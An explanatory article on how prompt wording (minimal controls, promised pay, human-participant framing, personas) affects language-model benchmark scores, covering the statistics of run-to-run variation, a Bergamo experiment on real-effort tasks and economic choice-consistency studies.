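# Minimal control prompts, incentives and human framings: which prompt best measures what a language model can do

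## What a control prompt is for

A prompt is the text a person or program gives to a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers measure what these models can do by giving them tasks with known answers and counting how many they get right. The same model can score differently when a task is worded differently, so some researchers keep the prompt as bare as they can. Others add things that matter to human test-takers, such as offers of money, threats, courtesy or a role to play, to find out whether the score changes.

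One sum is enough to show the difference:

| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Control | Add 347, 82 and 615. Reply with the word "Answer:" followed by the number. |
| Promise of pay | You will earn $0.50 for a correct answer. Add 347, 82 and 615. Reply with the word "Answer:" followed by the number. |
| Human framing | You are a human participant in a research experiment. Add 347, 82 and 615. Reply with the word "Answer:" followed by the number. |
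| Rude opening | Listen, you useless machine, and try not to botch this. Add 347, 82 and 615. Reply with the word "Answer:" followed by the number. |

All four versions have the same answer, 1,044. The control prompt contains only the task and the answer format. Each of the other versions is a treatment, meaning a changed prompt whose results researchers compare with the control's. A run is one independent attempt by a model at one task, and accuracy is the share of runs that the model gets right. If a model solves 80 of 100 such sums under the control and 84 under the promise of pay, the measured effect of the promise is 4 percentage points. Without the control, researchers could not tell whether 84 was high or low for that model.

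The subtraction makes sense only if the two prompts differ in one respect. If the pay version also urged the model to check its working, a better score could come from either change. Plainness is a matter of degree, too. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, took their baseline from a published reference prompt, and that prompt comes with a standing instruction telling the model that it is "a very intelligent assistant". The compliment sits inside the baseline. (They found no evidence that removing it noticeably changed average performance.)

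### Why anyone would offer a model money

The pay wording comes from experimental economics. Economists often give participants real-effort tasks, such as adding numbers, counting the zeros in a table, or turning a code back into letters. The work is dull and requires attention, so a participant with nothing at stake can click through it at random. The results then reflect boredom more than arithmetic ability. Paying for each correct answer gives participants a reason to make the effort.

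Economists explain this more generally with induced value theory, which *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists among the basic rules in the field's standard texts. The theory sets three conditions on a reward. Participants must prefer more of it to less, it must depend on what they do in the experiment, and it must outweigh whatever else they care about during the experiment. Cash meets the first condition well, but extra course credit does worse because not every student wants it.

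It is unclear whether payment incentives work on a language model, which has no use for money and will not receive any. Researchers have tried offering models payment in the prompt for two reasons. The first reason was to compare a model with people by giving it the same instructions, including the paragraph about payment. Of the 12 published model experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, four put a hypothetical payment into the prompt, six left it out, and two used it for some tasks only. The second reason was that models learn from text written by people, who respond to money, so a verbal offer might change how well models perform. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested this hypothesis in *Artificial Effort*, an experiment from the University of Bergamo. Wang and colleagues generally doubt that incentives transfer to models, because the payment rule exists to get truthful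 responses from human subjects, whereas a model generates its output by sampling from probabilities it learned in training.

### Capability and observed performance

A test score records what a model did under a given prompt, and researchers infer the model's capability from it. Cognitive scientists have distinguished performance from capability since the 1960s, when Noam Chomsky separated competence, the underlying ability, from performance, its expression in a particular setting. Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails out of anxiety. To avoid attributing knowledge or anxiety to models, they define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal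 conditions.

A prompt can hide what a model can do by requiring something extra. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which researchers showed models two sentences, "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", and asked which was better English. The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each sentence, without asking the question, and this often gave better results. A model can favour correct grammar in what it writes but lack the further skill of judging a sentence on request. Requiring an immediate answer is another common obstacle, because a model can then fail a problem that it solves when it may write out intermediate steps.

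Some researchers reject the distinction between competence and performance for machines. The linguist Roni Katzir argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so any failure is a failure of competence. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) interprets his argument to mean that a model's design, its trained weights and the preceding text fix the probabilities for the next word, so the model cannot perform below its competence. The same paper proposes a compromise that places competence in those probabilities and performance in what the model writes when prompted. The dispute matters less for testing than it may seem, because even on Katzir's view the preceding text is one of the inputs, so any score belongs to a model and a prompt together.

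### Three quantities under one name

A researcher who reports a model's "capability" may mean any of three figures, and each needs its own baseline.

The standard-prompt score is accuracy under one fixed prompt and fixed settings, identical for every model. It suits rankings and comparisons over time, and its natural baseline is a plain control prompt. Belotti and colleagues were referring to this score when they called their control condition "the cleanest measure" of each model's capability. Keeping the prompt and settings fixed is important. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, measured one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 55% on a set of science questions, averaged over 16 runs, compared with a published claim of 65%. Epoch attributed the gap to differences in evaluation settings but could not say which, because testers often do not report their prompt or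 temperature. The weakness of the standard-prompt score is that one wording may suit some models better than others.

The best attainable score is the highest accuracy that anyone reaches after serious effort to improve the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. Researchers call that effort elicitation. This score matters most where the worry is misuse, since a determined user will not stop at the first prompt. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK's AI Security Institute therefore wants dangerous abilities tested at the upper limit. The baseline is then the strongest set-up found so far, and a plain prompt is only the starting point. Testers can't be sure they have found the best set-up, so the score may be too low. It may also be too high if they keep adjusting a prompt until it fits the particular questions in the test.

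The human-matched score is a model's accuracy when it gets the same instructions as human participants. It is the appropriate score for claims that models do something better than people. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where matching the conditions reversed a conclusion. Researchers had found that people outperformed models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in heavily nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. A human-matched prompt may therefore be long, and if the human participants read a paragraph about payment, there is a case for including it, though payment details would be an unwanted addition to a standard prompt.

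Whether one of these figures deserves the name "capability" more than the others is a question that the experiments have to inform.

### Why one run is not enough

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one. Raising a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely token. Even then, the same prompt can produce different replies. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that one cause is batching, in which companies process many users' requests together. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences sometimes change the output.

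A model's answers can vary a lot between runs of the same prompt. Meincke and colleagues put each of 198 science questions to GPT-4o 100 times at temperature zero. On about 18% of the questions, the model was right in most runs but not all. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each multiple-choice question ten times. At a low temperature, the small model Llama-3-8B gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 53% of questions, compared with 98% for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. The small model's total score still varied by only about 0.4 points around an average of 59%, because individual answers flipped in both directions and mostly cancelled out. An average over many questions can therefore be quite steady even when a single run of a single question is poor evidence.

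How much a measured accuracy varies by chance depends on the number of runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard formula. If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of that proportion is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. For an accuracy of 70% over 20 runs, each with a fresh problem, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 0.10, so the interval runs from roughly 50% to 90%. With 2,000 runs, a hundred times as many, the standard error is a tenth as large and the interval narrows to between 68% and 72%. The difference between two prompts is less certain than either accuracy alone because both accuracies have sampling error. With 20 runs under each prompt and accuracies near 70%, the 95% interval for the difference extends about 28 percentage points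 to either side.

The calculation assumes a new problem for every run. Putting the same question to a model again reduces the error from random answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, with 16 models, 99 programming problems and five runs per problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. For the median model, unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for performance on new problems by only 14%. Repetition is the right method if the aim is to measure performance on those 99 problems alone.

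In experiments on wording, researchers can ask the same questions under both prompts and take the difference in score on each question, so that a hard question counts against both prompts equally. Miller recommends this method for comparing two models, and the arithmetic is the same for two prompts. A small sample can still miss a small effect. Zhou and colleagues estimate that their 99 problems could not reliably reveal a prompt effect smaller than about 5 points.

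### Three question sets

Much of the evidence on prompt wording comes from three multiple-choice tests. MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding) covers 57 subjects across the sciences, humanities and social sciences, with four options per question. Most of it tests knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and collaborators (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that the best models now score above 90%, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

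*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduces a harder successor to MMLU, with 12,032 questions in 14 fields. The researchers removed the MMLU questions that most of eight weaker models could answer, added new problems that call for reasoning, and raised the number of options to as many as ten, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 25% to about 10%. They also tested models with 24 styles of prompt. Scores shifted by 4 to 5 points on MMLU and by about 2 on MMLU-Pro, so the effect of wording depends partly on the test.

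GPQA Diamond is the smallest and most specialised of the three. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the full GPQA set of 448 four-option questions, which they designed to be hard to answer with a web search. One question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell the states apart. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most skilled non-experts got wrong, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). On the full set, experts in the relevant field scored 65%, and non-experts with web access and more than half an hour per question scored 34%.

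GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test came out. *GPQA Diamond*, the record kept by Vals AI, shows a top score of 95.45% by September 2026, when Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. Changing the prompt could raise that score by less than 5 points, though a bad prompt could still lower it by many. Most of the prompt experiments on these questions used older or weaker models, whose scores had room to rise as well as fall.

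## The Bergamo experiment: pay and human-participant wording on eight tasks

Belotti and colleagues ran the experiment behind the phrase "the cleanest measure" mainly to find out whether real-effort tasks still measure human effort when participants work online unsupervised. Prompts were only part of the study. A participant who earns money for each correct sum can give a screenshot to a language model and copy out the answer. The economist then records access to a good model as effort.

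The worry has some basis. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30% of participants on Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for paid studies, used language models for a text-summarising task. Fully automated participation seems to be rarer, and estimates of it are still low for most recruitment sites. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* that falling costs could change this. They had nine AI agents, programs in which a language model operates a web browser, complete a survey without help. Each completed survey cost between nothing (apart from electricity) and $1.81.

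### Twenty-three models and eight tasks

Belotti and colleagues tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between February 2025 and March 2026. They took eight tasks from the library of oTree, a program that economists use to run experiments. For each run, oTree generated a new problem. The researchers' software sent the model the written instructions and an image of the problem, then passed the model's answer back to oTree for checking. Only an exact match counted as correct, so a Sudoku with one wrong digit scored the same as no answer.

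Each of the 23 models attempted each of the eight tasks 20 times under each of five prompts. A cell is one combination of model, task and prompt, so each prompt has 184 cells and 3,680 runs. The table gives average accuracy across the models under the control prompt.

| Task | What the model had to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add three numbers of up to three digits | 100.0% |
| Pair summation | Find the two numbers in a 4 × 4 grid that add up to 10 | 97.6% |
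| Letter decoding | Use a key to turn seven digits back into letters | 94.1% |
| Sequence completion | Give the next number in a pattern | 90.0% |
| Distorted text | Copy 12 letters and digits from a warped image | 77.4% |
| String entry | Copy nine symbols, such as slashes, brackets and spaces | 37.0% |
| Counting zeros | Count the zeros in a table of 150 ones and zeros | 27.2% |
| Sudoku | Complete a 6 × 6 grid | 25.0% |

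What is hard for models isn't always hard for people. Anyone patient enough can count zeros, but seven of the 23 models failed at it in all 20 runs. On string entry, models tended to alter the spacing or the symbols and produce near misses. (The limit of 2,048 output tokens per answer may also have cost some models points on the longer tasks.)

Participants had a financial incentive to cheat. At $0.25 per correct answer, a participant who handed a 20-problem task to a model would have made between $2.66 with OpenAI's o3 and $3.92 with GPT-5.4, after paying for the model. Belotti and colleagues add that someone who used the best model for each task would reach 93.1% accuracy. That figure is probably a little high, because it depends on choosing the models after seeing their scores. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model chosen for string entry, got 75% under the control prompt but averaged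 64% under the other four.

### The five prompts

The researchers labelled their prompts T0 to T4. T0 is the control, and the other four combine two changes, one about pay and one about who the model is supposed to be.

| Part of the prompt | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are a human participant taking part in an academic research experiment", with its subject given as performance on cognitive tasks | no | no | no | yes | yes |
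| Notice that a series of puzzles or tasks will follow, with images, text or both | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "Your goal is to solve each task as accurately as possible." | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Statement that performance earns no payment or bonus | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| "You will earn a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer." | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Instructions to read the task carefully and use the exact answer format | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
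| **Mean accuracy** | 68.5% | 68.1% | 68.6% | 68.6% | 68.6% |

T0 is short, but it includes instructions to be as accurate as possible and to read carefully. Every prompt in the experiment, with or without the promise of $0.50, included a direct request for accuracy, so the experiment could not show whether pay makes a difference when the prompt contains no other request for good work.

T1 explicitly denies any pay, so it isn't a neutral control like T0, which doesn't mention money. Comparing T2 with T0 shows the effect of adding a promise of pay. Comparing T2 with T1 shows the effect of replacing a denial with a promise, and a model might conceivably react to the denial instead of the promise.

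The human framing tells the model in one sentence both that it is human and that it is in a research experiment. Both human-framed prompts also mention pay, so none of the five prompts adds only the human framing to T0.

### What the averages rule out

Promising pay instead of denying it raised mean accuracy by 0.5 points under the standard wording (T2 minus T1) but made no difference under the human wording (T4 minus T3), so the average effect of pay is about 0.25 points. The human framing has the same average effect, since it added 0.5 points when the prompt denied pay and nothing when the prompt promised it. The interaction, meaning how much the human framing changed the effect of pay, is −0.5 points (0.0 minus 0.5).

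All three figures arise because T1 scored half a point below the other prompts, which is about 18 fewer correct answers out of 3,680. By comparison, average accuracy under T0 ranged from 56.9% for o3 to 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, a gap of almost 26 points, and the gap between the easiest and hardest tasks was 75 points. Scores in this experiment therefore depended on the model and the task, and hardly at all on the prompt.

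Belotti and colleagues checked the averages with a binomial regression. It treats the number of correct answers in a cell like the number of heads in 20 tosses of a weighted coin, where the weight *p* is the model's true accuracy on that task under that prompt. The regression then assumes that

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + prompt effect + model effect + task effect.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which is 0 at an accuracy of 50% and about 0.78 at 68.5%. The model and task effects account for some models being better and some tasks being harder than others. The prompt effect is the shift in log-odds from T0, and is assumed to be the same for every model and task. The estimated shifts were −0.040 for T1, 0.005 for T2, 0.007 for T3 and 0.010 for T4, each with a standard error of 0.07. None is close to the shift of about 0.14 needed for statistical significance.

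A small change in log-odds changes accuracy by roughly that change times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. A rise of 0.1 therefore adds 2.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy but only 0.2 points at 98%. For two prompts with *N* runs each, the standard error of the difference in log-odds is roughly √(2 / (*N* × average *p*(1 − *p*))). With *N* = 3,680, a standard error of 0.07 implies an average *p*(1 − *p*) of about 0.11. Multiplying 0.07 by 0.11 gives a standard error of about 0.8 points in accuracy, or a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.5 points. Calculating the interval directly from the accuracies of individual cells gives ±1.4 points.

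The data thus put the average effect of adding a promise of pay to T0 between about −1.4 and +1.6 points. Combining both pay comparisons narrows the range to −0.9 to +1.4 points for a promise compared with a denial, and the range for the human framing is the same. The interaction is less certain, with a range of −2.7 to +1.7 points. The study's project page gives the effect of incentives on performance as "0%". The data don't support that much precision, but they do make a large average effect on these models and tasks very unlikely.

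Several p-values in the published regression tables are above 1, which is impossible, including 1.04 for T2 and 1.08 for the comparison of T0 with T1. The coefficients and standard errors give p-values of about 0.94 and 0.57 before any correction for multiple comparisons. The error doesn't affect the conclusion.

A more serious limitation of a regression with a single shift per prompt is that it can miss effects that cancel out. If a promise of money helped half the models and hurt the other half, the average effect could still be zero. Belotti and colleagues knew this and also looked at the cells one by one.

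### What a single cell can show

They plotted the effect of pay for all 184 model-task pairs, once under the standard wording and once under the human wording. They report that the vast majority of the 368 differences were within 10 points of zero, that the signs followed no pattern, and that the two plots did not resemble each other. They interpret the scatter as random variation.

About four-fifths of the differences were within 10 points, but many could hardly have been larger because models got nearly everything right on the easy tasks. On string entry, where most models' scores could rise or fall substantially, more than half of the differences exceeded 10 points. Claude Sonnet 4's score on distorted text fell from 85% to 40% when the human-framed prompt promised pay instead of saying there would be none.

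Chance alone could produce differences of this size. With 20 runs under each prompt, the margin of error is around 30 points, as calculated earlier. A drop as large as Claude Sonnet 4's should occur by chance about once in 300 comparisons, and there were 368 in this experiment. The overall scatter is also fairly close to what chance would produce. The typical difference (the root mean square) was 10.4 points under the standard wording and 10.8 under the human wording, compared with about 9.8 expected from random variation alone.

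By the same arithmetic, a cell showing no difference is weak evidence that pay has no effect on that model. If a model gets 10 out of 20 under both prompts, the true effect could still be 20 or 30 points in either direction. With accuracy near 50%, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect would require about 1,570 runs under each prompt.

Cells at 0% or 100% need a different calculation. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero when every answer is right, even though 20 correct answers don't prove that the model would never make a mistake. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the formula also fails in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 20 correct answers out of 20, that interval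 runs from about 84% to 100%, so a model with a perfect score on pair summation could still be failing one time in ten.

Belotti and colleagues did not publish a similar plot for the human framing, but their accuracy tables allow the comparison. GPT-5.2's results on distorted text stand out. It scored 65% under T0, 75% and 70% under the two standard prompts that mention pay, and 35% and 20% under the two human-framed prompts. Combining each pair of prompts gives 29 correct answers out of 40 without the human framing and 11 out of 40 with it. Chance would produce a gap this wide less than twice in 10,000 comparisons, and there are only 184 pairs of model and task. GPT-5.4 also did worse with the human framing, falling from 23 correct out of 40 to 15.

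One possible explanation is that warped letters look like a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. A model might be more reluctant to solve one when the prompt also tells it to be human. This is a guess, but the models' written replies could be used to check it. The result came from searching through finished data, so it needs new runs before anyone relies on it. At GPT-5.2's average price in the experiment, 400 more runs would cost less than $4, and the code and data are public. No replication seems to have appeared yet.

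If the effect is real, "no systematic effect" still describes the average over 23 models, but it is wrong for GPT-5.2 on this task. Researchers who use human framings with a particular model should test how the framings affect that model.

### Telling people from models by their response to pay

Belotti and colleagues suggest that their null result could help economists detect participants who use a model. If money motivates people but has no effect on models, a participant who does equally well on similar tasks with and without pay might be using one.

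The idea depends on people responding to money, which they sometimes do. In *What motivates effort*, DellaVigna and Pope recruited 9,861 online workers to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. According to a 2018 Mapping Ignorance article about the experiment, *What motivates effort?*, unpaid workers averaged 1,521 points. A small payment per point raised output by 33%, and even one cent per 1,000 points raised it by 24%.

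In other tasks, pay makes little difference. Araujo, Carbone and colleagues (2015), in *The Slider Task*, paid 148 students to drag on-screen sliders to their midpoints. Students who got half a cent per slider averaged 26.1 sliders in a two-minute round, and those who got eight cents averaged 27.3. Output was about 5% higher for a 1,500% increase in pay. The researchers calculated that an experiment would need about 90 people at each pay rate for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Eckartz (2014), in *Task enjoyment and opportunity costs in the lab*, examined why participants in an earlier experiment had worked surprisingly hard however they were paid. She considered whether they enjoyed the tasks, felt obliged to work, or had nothing better to do in the laboratory.

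A check based on pay would therefore flag many honest people, since a conscientious participant may work just as hard without pay. It would also miss many models, because a model's score on 20 problems varies so much by chance that it will often seem to respond to pay, as happened repeatedly on string entry. With large groups, an economist could tell whether the average participant responds to pay, but could not reliably screen individuals this way.

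The check could also miss people who use models selectively. Someone might do the unpaid problems carelessly by hand and use a model for the paid ones. Their accuracy would then rise with pay, as a genuine participant's is expected to. The Bergamo experiment could not test for this because its software sent every problem to a model.

Belotti and colleagues also suggest looking for changes in performance over a session, which seems more promising. People tend to improve with practice or get tired, whereas a model that receives each problem separately has no memory of the earlier ones. In the slider experiment, students completed over four more sliders per round by the end of the session than at the start, about four times the effect of the pay rise. Learning was much easier to detect than motivation, at least across a group. This approach may be less useful against an agent that remembers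 the whole session.

Direct checks also have problems. In the survey study by Rilla and colleagues, every agent failed at least one check, but no check caught them all. Written answers separated agents from people better than response times or self-ratings did. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recommends keystroke tracking, open-ended attention checks, and explicit instructions and questions about AI use. These methods check for signs that a machine produced the answer, so they don't require assumptions about how people respond to money.

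### Whether the control was the cleanest measure

Belotti and colleagues call T0 the cleanest measure of each model's capability because it is a minimal prompt, "devoid of any incentive or human framing". The experiment had no independent measure of capability, so they could not check which of the five prompts measured it best.

The results can't provide the missing argument for preferring T0. If all five prompts produce the same average accuracy, no prompt is better than the others on these tasks. A prompt that promises $0.50 would have led to the same conclusions about which tasks models can do.

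Equal averages across prompts could even be a reason not to use T0 alone. Each model has only 160 runs per prompt, which leaves a margin of about 5 points either way for the leading models, so the ranking at the top is unstable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tie for first place under T0, GPT-5.4 leads under T1, Claude Opus 4.5 under T2 and T4, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite under T3. If the wording makes no difference, it makes sense to combine all 800 runs for each model. Claude Opus 4.5 then averages 81.6%, GPT-5.4 81.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 81.0%, which is too close to name a winner.

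The average over all eight tasks makes any effect of wording look smaller, because it includes many cells that were unlikely to move. Under T0, 59 of the 184 cells were at exactly 100%, where no prompt could raise the score, and another 15 were at zero. But the null result holds without the four easiest tasks. On the other four together (distorted text, string entry, counting zeros and Sudoku), the promise of pay changed accuracy by about −0.1 points and the human framing changed it by +0.4 points, each with a margin of about 2 points either way.

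The experiment also lacked a positive control, a treatment that researchers expect to work and include to show that they could have detected an effect. One version of the prompt could have forbidden written working, for example, or included some solved examples. If accuracy had clearly changed under that version but not under the pay version, the experiment would have shown that some kinds of wording affect accuracy on these tasks but promises of money don't. Without such a control, the results don't show whether pay wording in particular does nothing or whether accuracy on these tasks is hard to change with any short addition to the prompt. The number of runs was large enough that the experiment would probably have detected an average shift of 2 or 3 points, but that doesn't show whether any wording could have caused one. Belotti and colleagues favour a broader explanation, that models have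 no effort to adjust, but their accuracy scores alone can't establish this.

The best defence of T0 is that it requires the fewest assumptions. A researcher who puts money in the prompt has to choose an amount, a currency and a condition for payment, and another laboratory may choose differently. A plain prompt involves fewer choices, so it is easier to reproduce and to keep the same from year to year. It also contains no false statements, whereas T2 contains a promise of money that nobody will pay and T3 contains a claim that the model is human.

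A plain prompt is safer with new models too. The averages come from 23 models, and wording that did not affect these may affect a later one. GPT-5.2 may already be an example. Its score on distorted text under T0 is close to its scores under the other prompts without the human framing, but averaging all five prompts would have lowered its result by including the two human-framed ones. Convenience and caution are good reasons to use T0 as the standard prompt and report that score by default, but the experiment did not find that T0 measures capability more accurately than the prompts with pay or human framing.

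## Economic choice experiments, where the baseline copies human procedure

Some questions researchers ask models have no correct answer, such as how to divide $100 with a stranger. Accuracy can't show which prompt is best for these questions, so researchers need another basis for choosing a control. Wang and colleagues based theirs on the instructions that economists give to people. Their control is far longer than the Bergamo control and mentions the model's payoff in its third sentence.

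They argue that prompts serve different purposes in the two kinds of task. In translation, mathematics and programming, people adjust a prompt to get more answers right. An economic experiment aims to measure how a model behaves and whether it behaves like a person. A new wording that makes a model give away $10 more changes the result but doesn't improve it.

The 12 published experiments in their review show the same split. The four that always mentioned pay were mainly about choices, such as dividing money or taking a smaller sum sooner, while the six that never mentioned it mainly used tests with correct answers, such as pattern puzzles and logic problems. This is partly because it is hard to ask a model to divide $100 without mentioning money.

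### A control prompt with six ingredients

The main task comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023). A model has 100 points to invest in two assets, A and B. Each point returns a stated number of dollars, which differs between the assets. The model then receives the return from either A or B, with a 50% chance of each. The rates change in each of 25 rounds. In a social version of the task, the model and an anonymous partner take the place of the two assets.

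Wang and colleagues ran each version 100 times with four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two much smaller ones, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took most of their baseline from laboratory practice.

| Part of the baseline | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| A payment rule: one round, drawn at random, determines the payoff | Linking choices to earnings encourages people to choose truthfully |
| A worked example: 90 points in A and 10 in B pay $72 or $2 | Examples help people understand a complex task |
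| Comprehension questions | They show whether a participant has understood |
| One question at a time, with earlier rounds still visible | People make such decisions in sequence |
| Freedom to choose any split | A list of options may prompt a model to recall memorised text or guess the aim |
| No stated age, sex, education, ethnicity or occupation | Economists don't usually recruit by such traits unless the study is about them |

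Wang and colleagues doubt that the payment rule affects a model, but they recommend keeping it so that people and models read similar instructions.

The published prompts differ from this description. They contain the worked example but no comprehension questions, and the baseline described as having no persona begins "I want you to act as a human decision maker", which assigns a vague identity.

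### Scoring choices for consistency

Economists can't mark a single investment as right or wrong, but they can check whether several investments fit together. Suppose a model makes these two choices:

| | Return per point | Points invested | Payoff if A is drawn | Payoff if B is drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | A $2, B $1 | 20 in A, 80 in B | $40 | $80 |
| Round 2 | A $1, B $2 | 70 in A, 30 in B | $70 | $60 |

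In round 1, the model could have bought the round 2 payoffs of $70 and $60 for 95 points (35 for the $70 and 60 for the $60). It chose $40 and $80 instead, which implies it preferred them. In round 2, the $40 and $80 would have cost only 80 points, yet the model chose $70 and $60. No fixed ranking in which more money is better can explain both choices.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including longer ones across several rounds. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when every choice in it maximises the same well-behaved utility function, meaning a consistent scoring of outcomes.

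The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest number *e*, from 0 to 1, for which the contradictions disappear when only alternatives costing at most *e* times the budget count as affordable. A proof in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) implies that, for two contradictory choices, the index is the larger of the two cost ratios. In the example, the ratios are 95/100 and 80/100, so the CCEI is 0.95. Reducing the budgets by 5% is enough to remove one side of the contradiction.

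A perfect score doesn't require good judgement. A program that put 50 points in each asset every round, without reading the rates, would score 1, because its choices always maximise the product of the two payoffs. A program that put everything in A would also score 1, even in rounds where B paid ten times as much. Andrews points out more generally that coherent choices can serve a terrible objective. The index does detect random choice, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that all four models scored higher than simulated participants who allocated points at random.

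### Baseline scores and the effect of layout

The table shows the average CCEI under the baseline and two treatments. One put all 25 questions in a single prompt, and the other offered 21 splits in steps of five points.

| Model | Task | Baseline | All questions at once | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
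| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

In comparable experiments, groups of people have averaged between 0.881 and 0.980 on the risk task and between 0.860 and 0.967 on the social task. GPT-4o and DeepSeek scored above both ranges, and so close to 1 that no treatment could have raised their scores by more than 0.006. For these two models, the experiment therefore almost entirely tested what lowers consistency.

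Both treatments clearly lowered the scores of the small models. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives less support for reasoning in sequence. Alternatively, a small model may mix up the rates for different questions when it has to write 25 answers in a row. If so, some of its answers should fit a neighbouring question's rates better than those of their own question.

The multiple-choice treatment changed the wording of the question as well as the answer format. The baseline asks "What is your allocation?", whereas the multiple-choice version asks "Which is the best?", as if one option were correct. Some of the fall in scores could come from that change. Chen and colleagues had found a similar weakness in the older GPT-3.5. Its consistency dropped when they offered 11 options, or when they quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, even though the new price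 format left the available choices the same.

### Removing the pay, and raising it

Wang and colleagues conjecture in their main text that removing the hypothetical pay would change little, and they report a test of this in the supplement. Without the payment rule, GPT-4o's CCEI on the risk task fell by a statistically significant but tiny 0.004 (p = 0.023), and they found no substantial effect on any model.

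This is weaker evidence about pay than it looks, because the treatment deleted the sentence about drawing one round for payment but still described returns in dollars and referred to "your payoff" in the worked example. On the risk task, the researchers also replaced an instruction to maximise the payoff with one to choose the solutions "that you like most", so either change could explain GPT-4o's small drop. On the social task, both versions said "that you like most", so only the payment rule differed, and the supplement reports no such drop.

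Raising the stakes had a larger effect on one model, Qwen. When the researchers multiplied the returns by 10, 100 and 1,000, its score on the risk task fell from 0.980 to 0.932, 0.899 and 0.802, and its score on the social task fell from 0.994 to 0.935 at the highest stakes. Multiplying every return by the same number doesn't change which alternatives are affordable, so a consistent chooser has no reason to become less consistent. Wang and colleagues call the result surprising.

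Qwen may have been reacting to the size of the numbers rather than the money. At the highest stakes, a point that originally returned $0.80 returned $800, while the worked example still used returns of $0.80 and $0.20. Quoting the original returns in cents would separate the two explanations, because the numbers would be 100 times larger but the stakes would be the same.

### Personas changed preferences but not consistency

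Wang and colleagues tried 14 personas. Eight were demographic: male, female, young child, elderly, elementary-school education, college education, Asian and African American. The other six were occupations: mathematician, public relations specialist, journalist, investment fund manager, economist and legislator. They compared each persona's CCEI with the baseline for four models and two tasks, making 112 comparisons. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

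The same personas often changed what the models did in four economic games. In the dictator game, a player decides how to divide $100. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. In the public goods game, a player decides how much of $20 to contribute to a shared project. In the bomb game, a player opens any number of 100 boxes and earns $1 for each, but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb.

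Personas significantly changed the results in 100 of 280 game comparisons (35.7%). The figure was 12.5% for the public goods game and 51.8% for the smallest offer a model would accept in the ultimatum game. Occupations had an effect more often than demographic traits (48.3% against 26.3%), but the occupational prompts also listed the job's duties, so the extra text may have contributed. Offering multiple choice changed 55% of the game results.

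These percentages count significant differences and don't measure their size. GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 in all 100 baseline runs of the dictator game. With no variation in the baseline, even a small change would count as significant.

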